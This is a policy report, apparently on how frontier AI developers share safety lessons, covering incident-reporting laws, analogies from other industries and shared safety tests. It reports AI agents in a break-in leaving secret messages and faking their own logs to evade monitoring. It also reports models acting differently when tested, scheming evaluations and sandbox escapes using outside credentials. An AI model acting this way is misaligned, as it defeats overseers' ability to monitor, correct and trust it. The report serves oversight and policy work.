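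Companies in other industries have used safety standards in this way. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled against a maker of steel tubing for electrical wires, which had packed a standards association's meeting with supporters who would vote to keep plastic tubing out of a safety code. In AI, smaller developers have already complained about unequal access to government rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the biggest companies had read the administration's unpublished framework for reviewing models, while open-source developers had largely been left out.

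Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this. Only frontier models would need testing, so a small company with weaker models would have nothing to pay. Open-source developers would have a seat on the board, and independent experts would outnumber the companies. Hassabis also expects developers to want the "frontier" label for its prestige. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, gives another argument for such a body: the alternative might be a regulator controlled by the White House.

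These safeguards would answer much of Gomez's objection if the Authority adopted them, but they come from the July essay, and the three companies have not said publicly which of them they have kept. The exemption for weaker models also does not help a developer just above the threshold, such as Moonshot. The best protection would be to let outsiders help set the threshold and decide which safeguards count as equivalent. A developer of open models might then show that it had removed dangerous material from the training data instead of promising to run a filter.

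Leaving open developers out would be bad for safety as well as unfair. A company can withdraw a hosted model after finding a fault, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so testing before release matters more for an open model.

### The UK's plan for shared technical practice

The British government is attempting something similar in public. On 12 October 2026, its AI Security Institute announced in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it would work with developers and others on the technical practices they most urgently need. The institute argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the methods for controlling it, and that dangers now appear earlier, during a model's development. It does not intend to impose requirements, but the resulting practices could later become the basis of formal standards.

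The institute is well placed to spread lessons because it has inside knowledge of several competing developers. It has announced collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and in July it published early lessons from attacking the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their models. It can also download and test Chinese models without needing permission. Anything it publishes is available to DeepSeek and xAI as well as to the Forum's members, though it has to leave out details that would help an attacker. After its own hacking tests went wrong in July, it published an account of the incident and then, on 1 October, an update on the repairs it had made and the work that remained.

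An international network of government AI safety institutes has ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya but not China. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that in July the network finished its first guidance on how to test models.

The institute's weakness is that it depends on the companies' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but notes that it cannot legally compel a company to share a model. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came to the same conclusion in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report lists ten gaps in British policy, including the missing power to demand access and the absence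 of independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop dangerous development.

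## Laws that require incident reports

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring companies to report AI incidents, but Britain has not. So far, these laws require companies to inform governments, but do not require anyone to pass the information on to other developers, whose systems may have the same fault.

### What companies have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident".

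1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The law reserves that term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
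4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour do not count.

The first three categories require actual harm, so only the fourth can cover a near miss. According to an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), late amendments meant to satisfy opponents limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. The amendments also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

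The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories but a much shorter deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of deciding that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. The second condition stops a company from gaining time by putting off its formal conclusion.

The EU's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) covers many more incidents, including serious cyberattacks in which nobody is hurt.

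| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| What counts as an incident | The four categories above | The same four | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violation of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach |
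| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
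| Near misses | Only dangerous deception of the developer | Only dangerous deception of the developer | No separate report, but reports on serious incidents include data on related near misses |
| Internal testing | Covered, except tests designed to bring out deception | Covered, with the same exception | Covered, from development onwards |
| Whether other developers learn the contents | Only what appears in a yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | Only what appears in a yearly report, from 2028 | No routine sharing |

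The EU's duties also apply to more developers. Kodama and Chen explain that these duties begin at 10²⁵ training calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the two American laws. California and New York require every developer above their threshold to report incidents, but they can fine only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compares the different choices other states have made. Illinois has approved a law that sets the same deadlines as California's and requires outside audits, while a bill in Michigan would let developers decide whether and how to report. Australia has announced its own law.

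### Why California got no report on Hugging Face

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told state legislators that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to the local news site Mission Local, the office later said that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

For the first three categories this is clearly right. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage came nowhere near $1 billion.

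The fourth category is harder to rule out. METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. The law exempts only tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack. Whether the episode qualifies therefore depends on whether it showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law doesn't define how much of an increase is material. An official could reasonably decide that it didn't, since the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test. But Snow gave the state's view 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their full accounts, so the state may not have known about the faked logs. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation of the break-in.

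A company's lawyers usually interpret this phrase first, because the state learns of most incidents only if the company decides to report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the state receives no reports, it cannot easily tell whether there were no incidents or companies judged that none qualified.

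Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

### Why the EU got one, and what it could do with it

OpenAI notified the EU. The Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, and it applies throughout a model's life, so it covered these models even though they were still being tested. The five-day deadline runs from when a company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI's investigators learned this on 20 July, so a first report was due by 25 July.

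The EU asks for much more detail than California, whose form requires little beyond a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. A first report under the Code covers the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the problem, and sends a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that.

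However, the Code leaves the investigation to the company itself and has no procedure for sending the findings to other developers. OpenAI could have met every deadline without Anthropic hearing anything. Anthropic began searching its records because of OpenAI's public announcement, which the Code did not require.

One passage of the Code does come close to requiring companies to learn from competitors. Signatories must update their risk report on a model if they have reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such a reason include serious incidents and near misses involving "a similar model", which it defines broadly enough to include another company's. So after July, Google arguably had to consider whether the break-in at Hugging Face undermined its own safety case, though a company can't respond to near misses it hasn't heard about.

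The American laws would spread lessons slowly even if companies reported everything. If the break-in had qualified in California, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, and other developers would have waited for the first yearly summary, due in January 2027. The summary must also be anonymous. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials would have to leave out most of the technical detail that other developers would need, or readers could guess which company was involved. New York's office has a little more freedom because it can add anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

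### GovAI's proposed repairs

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara from 18 September 2026, makes seven recommendations to American states and the EU. Most would help people find or disclose faults, and only one deals directly with what other developers do afterwards.

Two of the recommendations would make faults easier to find. The first is for more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to the company running it. Hugging Face, for instance, could not tell whose agent had broken in. The second is for a rule on which data developers must keep. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion seven months after it happened because it still had the records.

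GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, which would help establish what went wrong. The outside review of the Hugging Face incident shows why the investigator's independence matters. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked. They could explain a good deal about the agents but much less about the company, whose staff had missed several warnings, and other developers need to know about both.

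Three more recommendations are that states and the EU extend compulsory reporting to near misses, include incidents during training, testing and internal use, and try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Adding near misses would change the most. It could have alerted a regulator to the agents' unauthorised message board in May, more than a month before the break-in. It could also overwhelm a small office with reports, since developers run hundreds of thousands of tests and models behave oddly in many of them. A workable rule would need a clear criterion, such as whether a model got past a restriction that its developer had deliberately set. Including incidents during training, testing and internal use matters less in the EU, where the Code already covers a model's whole life.

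The last recommendation, on adoption, is that developers make plans to fix their failures, that somebody check they have carried them out, and that the lessons go to the whole industry. Current laws lack this part most, and it is difficult to do well. A regulator can check whether OpenAI has closed a particular gap, but it may not know enough about xAI's systems to say where the same gap would be. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that a developer might revise its safety framework after hearing about a danger elsewhere. A developer might also read the notice and do nothing, unless the regulator asked for a reply.

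Regular reports could show when a remedy had stopped working on a stronger model, though no reporting rule can ensure that it will still work.

### The federal government's process

Within days of demanding immediate disclosure in October, the White House task force put Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A day later, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, joined the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in publishing voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents (Hoefer, 2026).

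The voluntary practices define incidents better than the state laws do. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if this affects nobody outside the company. The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly qualify, and the visa applications probably would too. The definition excludes events where an outsider tricked the model into misbehaving, which separates jailbreaks from cases where the model went wrong by itself. A near miss is an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

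The agencies also ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. OpenAI did much less than this after its alert in June.

Companies can ignore these practices, though, and the reports would go to the three agencies rather than to competitors. NIST already writes technical guidance for the industry, so it could turn the reports into advice for all developers. The outside auditors due by 31 December may help more, because an auditor who could read a company's test records might find incidents that the company had missed or decided not to report.

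Congress may replace this arrangement. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a bill called the FRONTIER Act, which would combine incident reports with independent audits and override state law on three functions. California's SB 53 already allows the state's emergency office to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own, if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. New York's law has a similar provision but still requires copies of the reports.

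### Whether compulsory reports make companies less candid

The main objection to these laws is that they could leave everyone knowing less. Companies already hesitate to warn each other in writing for fear of lawsuits, and Hoefer points out that a candid official report could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company's lawyers might therefore tell staff to write less down, keep investigations narrow and describe each event so that it falls just short of the legal definition of an incident.

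The laws also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. Under California's SB 53, the 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never searches its records never has to report any incidents they contain. Anthropic took about two months to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. The tip was too minor to require a report, but a serious incident could have gone unreported for just as long without breaking the deadline.

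Nobody has yet measured how reporting duties affect what AI companies write down. The best incident accounts of 2026 were largely voluntary, and Anthropic withdrew part of its first explanation, which a company expecting a lawsuit might have been slower to do. This gives some support to the objection that reporting duties make companies less candid, but voluntary reporting also allowed Google to stay silent.

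The usual reply is a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from some legal consequences if they report honestly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, as summarised by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes to protect developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. It would also penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting, which it suggests approved auditors could help detect. Both parts are necessary, because protection alone would let a company file a vague report and still be protected.

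Existing protections are weaker. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so journalists and competitors cannot use those laws to obtain them. But California's SB 53 does not prevent anyone from using a report in court, and the state's attorney general, who enforces the law, may pass reports to other parts of government. The law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

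A safe harbour could also protect too much. If reporting a reckless test freed a company from paying the people it had harmed, the company would have less reason to avoid recklessness. A better rule would protect only the report and let victims sue using other evidence, such as the company's logs. But the company would then have a reason to keep fewer logs, so this would work only if the law also required developers to keep certain records. The EU's Code already requires companies to keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

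Secrecy is the harder problem for learning between developers. Companies will be more candid if their reports stay confidential, but competitors learn nothing from reports they can't see. A regulator could publish the fault and keep the account of who knew what confidential. In July, a two-line notice telling developers to check that their test machines were really offline would have been enough for most of them, and it wouldn't have had to name Irregular or any of its customers. Aviation's confidential reporting system works on a similar principle.

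Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has proposed going further, with mandatory, voluntary and public reporting channels and an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. The agency could gather its own evidence and publish what other developers need to know without releasing the company's report.

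## How rocket makers, nuclear plants and chemical firms learned from each other

AI developers have had only a few years to learn from one another's failures, and most of their industry bodies and reporting laws are even newer. Rocket makers, nuclear plants, chemical firms and airlines have had decades, with mixed results. American nuclear plants improved a great deal after the accident at Three Mile Island, but members of a voluntary chemical safety programme improved no faster than other firms, and a new company's first rocket still usually fails.

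### Rockets

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, studied orbital launches worldwide from 1957 to 2004. They estimated how an organisation's chance of failure on its next launch depended on its number of past successes and failures. They found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly.

This common method has a flaw that makes the finding less certain. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tested the method on simulated data in which every attempt had the same 1% chance of failure and nobody learned anything. The method still usually showed strong evidence of learning. In one data set, each past failure appeared to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, more than the entire 1% risk.

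The reason is that each failure ends a run of successes, so it always comes when the count of successes since the last failure is at its highest. This makes accumulated success look dangerous in the calculation, and past failures must then look protective to keep the average right. With a different method, the same researchers found little evidence that liver transplant surgeons learned from failure. They did not reanalyse the rocket launches, so Madsen and Desai's result may still be right, but it is weak evidence on its own.

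A simpler test of learning between companies is whether a newcomer benefits from arriving late, when its engineers can study decades of accidents and it can hire people from older companies. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* lists 18 failures in 40 first flights of new rockets since 2010. An older count in The Space Review, from Sputnik to the early 2000s, has 21 failures among 48 rocket families. The failure rate has hardly changed. Governments were behind most of the earlier rockets, whereas twelve on Slingshot's list were a private company's first attempt at orbit, and nine of those failed.

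Experienced developers do much better. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) found that American developers with at least five successful launches failed about one time in ten on the first two flights of a new or modified rocket. Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* reports eight failures in 259 orbital launch attempts in 2024. Most of that year's launches used well-tried rockets.

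| Flights | Failures | Failure rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flights of rocket families, 1957 to early 2000s | 21 of 48 | 44% | The Space Review |
| First flights of new rockets since 2010 | 18 of 40 | 45% | Slingshot |
| – a private company's first orbital rocket | 9 of 12 | 75% | Slingshot |
| – all others | 9 of 28 | 32% | Slingshot |
| Third flights of new rockets since 2010 | 1 of 18 | 6% | Slingshot |
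| First two flights of new or modified rockets by experienced US developers, 1980–2017 | 15 of 151 | 10% | Cross and Vesely |
| All orbital launches in 2024 | 8 of 259 | 3% | Slingshot |

The 75% is better compared with the 32% than with the 10%, because many of the 151 flights used an existing rocket with, say, a different upper stage. Slingshot's list also leaves out a few Chinese start-ups that reached orbit at the first attempt, so the newcomers' true failure rate is probably below 75%. Some start-ups choose to find faults by flying because they cannot afford years of ground tests. Even with these allowances, much of the industry's experience seems to stay inside the companies that gained it.

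Part of the explanation may be that experience lies in how people work. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in a study for NASA, found that human error caused more launch failures than unreliable parts did. A newcomer can buy a proven valve more easily than it can copy how another company checks its work. But developers can still benefit from earlier experience by reusing hardware. Cross and Vesely estimated the risk for one hypothetical new rocket at 13.4% on its first flight, and at about 9% if it reused motors and engines that had already flown on other rockets.

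The low failure rate on third flights suggests that companies learn faster from their own failures, but some of the worst rockets never reach a third flight. *Small Launchers* (Kulu, 2025) describes two American start-ups that gave up before then. Relativity Space raised more than $1.3 billion and cancelled its first rocket after one unsuccessful flight. ABL lost its first rocket in flight and its second in a ground test, then turned to making missiles.

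The FAA's draft guide *Probability of Failure Analysis* estimates the failure probability of a rocket with fewer than two flights from vehicles that other companies developed in similar circumstances, so a newcomer in the US can't rely on the leading companies' records. Similar caution would make sense when assessing a new AI developer, because its first very capable model may repeat mistakes that Anthropic or OpenAI made years before.

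### Nuclear power

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody died, but the accident and rising costs led American utilities to cancel nearly 100 planned or unfinished plants over the following years. By the end of 1979 the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and raise standards. The standard history is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011) summarises the book, including Rees's point that the utilities also hoped to escape stricter regulation. It also reprints a 2010 statement by INPO's chief executive, James Ellis.

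INPO inspects each plant about every two years. Its teams include staff on loan from other utilities, who bring what they see back to their own companies. More than 13,000 people had served on loan in this way by 2010. After an inspection, INPO rates the plant and briefs the owner's chief executive in front of the managers responsible. The chief executives of all the utilities also meet once a year to go through the ratings, a method that Stoneturn Consultants call "management by embarrassment".

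Embarrassment alone was not always enough to make members act. During INPO's first five years, several ignored its findings, so it introduced the numerical ratings and wrote blunter reports. The industry's collective insurer accepts only INPO members and uses the ratings to set premiums, so low ratings can also cost members money. INPO has pressed owners to shut reactors down until they fixed a fault, and in one case a company's board replaced its executives after INPO complained about them.

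INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO had twice shown the commission its private assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered one shutdown as a result. INPO otherwise keeps its reports confidential. At first it sent every report to the whole industry, but it later sent each one only to the plant's owner, a change Ellis credits with more open discussion of problems. Other plants still learn from the visiting inspectors and from INPO's analyses of incidents.

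In the early 1980s the typical nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have made at constant full power, and it shut down automatically seven times a year. By 2010 it produced more than 91% and usually had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level. These gains also paid for themselves, because a reactor sells no electricity while it is shut down. RLHF spread among AI developers for a similar reason.

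It is harder to say how much of this was INPO's doing. Ellis was describing the organisation he ran, and every utility belonged to it, so there were no non-members to compare. The government also tightened its rules after the accident, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protesters and regulators. Inspections, insurance and regulation probably reinforced one another.

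Some lessons still took decades to reach every plant. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a watchdog group highly critical of the regulator, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that had not been made at every plant. At least 62 plants lacked one or more of them. The regulator had treated some of these problems as solved since 1978. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Later reviews concluded that the plant and the regulator could have prevented this by following procedures they already had.

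### Chemicals

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The whole industry's reputation suffered because most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 its main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

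Members set their own targets and reported their own progress, and the programme did not require outside verification. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time King and Lenox studied the programme, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox used the emissions data that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and industry. About 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996.

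Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and possibly a little more slowly. The estimated shortfall was 0.045 points a year on a scale where firms typically differed by about 0.8. It was statistically significant in the simpler comparison, but not when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. They therefore have much better evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it down.

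Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, firms outside the programme cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, and members only about 2 points faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to non-members. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

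Their main explanation is that membership shielded firms from criticism. A firm could join, tell critics that it followed the industry's code, and carry on as before, since outsiders couldn't easily tell the difference. Bhopal had threatened the industry's reputation, which a trade association can repair without reducing pollution. An AI developer can use a safety framework in the same way if the framework contains no thresholds and nobody checks it.

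The chemical industry later toughened Responsible Care. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report crediting his research with Lenox for directly helping to improve Responsible Care. That research was possible only because the law required firms to publish their emissions. AI developers have no comparable duty to publish how often their models break out of restrictions, so a similar study of them would be very hard.

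### Aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood how low they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The American government set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send accounts of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and alerts whoever can fix the hazard. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension, which gives people a reason to report early. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

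The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked to other dangerous industries for lessons, reports that major airline accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991. The number of flights grew at least tenfold between 1955 and 1991, so the accident rate per flight fell by roughly 97% or more.

Confidential reports can explain only part of this, because they began two decades into the period and airlines were also adopting jet engines, better radar and flight simulators. The reports also can't measure danger directly, because reporting is voluntary. In *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010), Desai points to research finding that older airlines, which have more experience of failure, have fewer accidents. But *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists a well-known airline study among those that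 use the flawed method. The evidence for confidential reporting is mainly the particular hazards it has revealed, and nobody has convincingly measured how many accidents it has prevented.

### What learning depended on, and whether AI has it

The clearest difference between INPO and Responsible Care is that a bad nuclear plant faced consequences. Two cases cannot prove that this was decisive, because INPO also had far fewer members and regulation limited competition between utilities. Offshore oil adds some support, since from 2004 to 2009 workers died at more than four times the rate per hour in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both.

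European regulators required companies to show that they had a complete system for managing safety. The US government relied on standards from the industry's lobby group, and one insider told the Deepwater Horizon commission that these standards were the "lowest common denominator". Companies already knew how to run a safer rig, but that knowledge was not enough to prevent the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. The US government made safety management systems compulsory only after the disaster, almost two decades after Britain did.

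AI is closer to chemicals than to nuclear power in this respect. The standards body that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are planning could not stop a member from selling its models, and AI developers have no collective insurer to charge careless members more. The government took an Anthropic model off the market in June 2026, but it has no settled procedure for doing so when a developer ignores a known fault. In AI's favour, there are so few frontier developers that an inspector could visit them all several times a year.

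The nuclear industry was also helped by the utilities' fear that one bad accident anywhere could close every plant, which is what Rees's title refers to. Chemical firms had a milder version of this fear after Bhopal, and it led them to create a programme but not to enforce it. AI developers are somewhat exposed to each other's incidents, since the White House responded to Anthropic's incidents in October by demanding prompt reports from every company. But they also gain from each other's troubles, because a business can switch chatbots within days, whereas a household could not change its electricity supplier when a reactor failed. Only an accident bad enough to bring restrictions on the whole industry would reliably hurt every developer.

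AI developers have their greatest advantage over these industries in studying small failures. In the early 1980s, the roughly 70 American reactors averaged seven automatic shutdowns each per year, which gave engineers about 500 events a year to study. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of records in its review of the 2026 intrusions. Those records preserve the commands a model gave and often its written reasoning, whereas crash investigators may have to work from wreckage. Researchers can also rerun the same situation with one detail changed, as Anthropic did after the intrusions. But somebody has to look at the records, and a model that behaves well whenever a situation looks like a test will leave fewer small failures to find.

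AI's greatest disadvantage is that it changes so quickly. A reactor runs for 40 years or more, so a lesson from one plant can still be useful to another a decade later. Frontier developers release a new model every few months, which makes each release more like a rocket's first flight than its fiftieth. Cross and Vesely warn that new technologies may fail in ways nobody has seen before, and their estimates, which are based on past flights, cannot include such failures. But developers carry over much of their training data, methods and monitoring from one model to the next, just as rocket makers reuse engines.

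Software is also much easier to repair. An AI company can update a filter for all its users in a day, while nuclear plants went without some known improvements for years. Copying a repair from another company takes more work. The detector in Anthropic's newer misuse filter is built for a particular model, so a competitor would have to train its own. But a competitor could use a collection of jailbreaks, or a rule that testers must check that their machines are offline, with almost no adaptation.

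### Learning after the worst accident

These industries all survived their worst accidents and did much of their learning afterwards. Utilities founded INPO after Three Mile Island, chemical firms created Responsible Care after Bhopal, and the American government started confidential reporting after the TWA crash. AI developers could not learn this way from the worst kind of AI catastrophe, because nobody would survive it.

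Their record before those accidents is less encouraging. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged his employer to warn its other customers. The company had not done so by March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another of its reactors, and the operators made the same mistake.

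Another firm could have learned nearly everything it needed to know from the Davis-Besse incident or United's close call, but in each case the lesson got across only after an accident. AI developers did better in July 2026, when OpenAI's announcement was enough to prompt Anthropic's search, but Google's silence about its own intrusions fits the older pattern.

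## Shared safety tests and whether newer models do better on them

Safety tests that outsiders can run on models from several companies are the closest thing AI has to the chemical industry's emissions data. These tests have spread widely, even to some late adopters. Newer models do better on many of them, but the progress is uneven, and models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

### Who uses whose tests

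A safety test consists of a set of tasks, software that runs a model on them, and a rule for scoring what the model does. In May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Researchers who write a test in Inspect can run it on any company's model, and others can repeat it exactly. METR has since moved its own tests to Inspect.

Anthropic built its auditing tool Petri on Inspect and released it for free in October 2025. In Petri, one AI model plays the user over a long conversation and makes up the results of any software the tested model tries to use. Another model then reads the transcript and scores it for faults such as deception and flattery. Anthropic used Petri to test 14 models from several developers, and outside researchers have since used it to compare Claude with Google's and OpenAI's models.

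Late adopters report results on tests that others wrote. xAI's model cards use MASK and a virology test, both written outside the company, and xAI took its sycophancy test from Anthropic's researchers. For Nature, DeepSeek added safety results from public test sets, including a collection of attacks that Anthropic had published. Moonshot used open-source software to attack Kimi K2. Chinese researchers outside these companies test for more severe dangers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers hacking, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and models that copy themselves.

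Shared safety tests have spread further among developers than most of the safeguards they measure, probably because running a public test costs little and doesn't commit a company to anything. A developer can publish the results it likes and leave out the rest. Outside evaluators make such selective reporting harder, at least when they choose the tests themselves.

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means secretly working against their developers' wishes. It examined OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It advised Anthropic not to release that early version, and Anthropic trained the model further before launch. METR has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and has tested DeepSeek's and Alibaba's without needing those companies' help.

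Evaluators often get little time and depend on the developer for much of their evidence. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Three months earlier, METR (2026) had tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its own hardest software tasks and found them too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

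Outside researchers can get better access to an AI developer after an accident. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Relying on a few evaluators also creates shared weaknesses, as the fault at Irregular showed. AISI had to pause its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident in July. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

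### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards so that the tests would measure the models themselves.

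The main benefit was a second set of ideas about what could go wrong. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that a tester has an enormous number of choices when designing a scenario, and that "no single research team can explore the full space." A company that tests only its own models tends to look for faults it has already seen.

In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, while the other three OpenAI models tested often raised more concerns than either Claude model. Publishing a result that favoured a competitor makes Anthropic's tests more credible.

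According to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*, the Claude models in OpenAI's tests refused to answer up to 70% of questions when they were unsure, whereas o3 and o4-mini refused far less often and made up many more answers. A single score would have hidden this difference, but each company could see another way of handling uncertainty, with different drawbacks for users.

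The exercise came too late to change the models it covered, since customers were already using them. It also did not end the mistrust between the companies. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking its terms of service.

### Newer models against older ones from the same developer

Anthropic has reported one of the largest improvements. It put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

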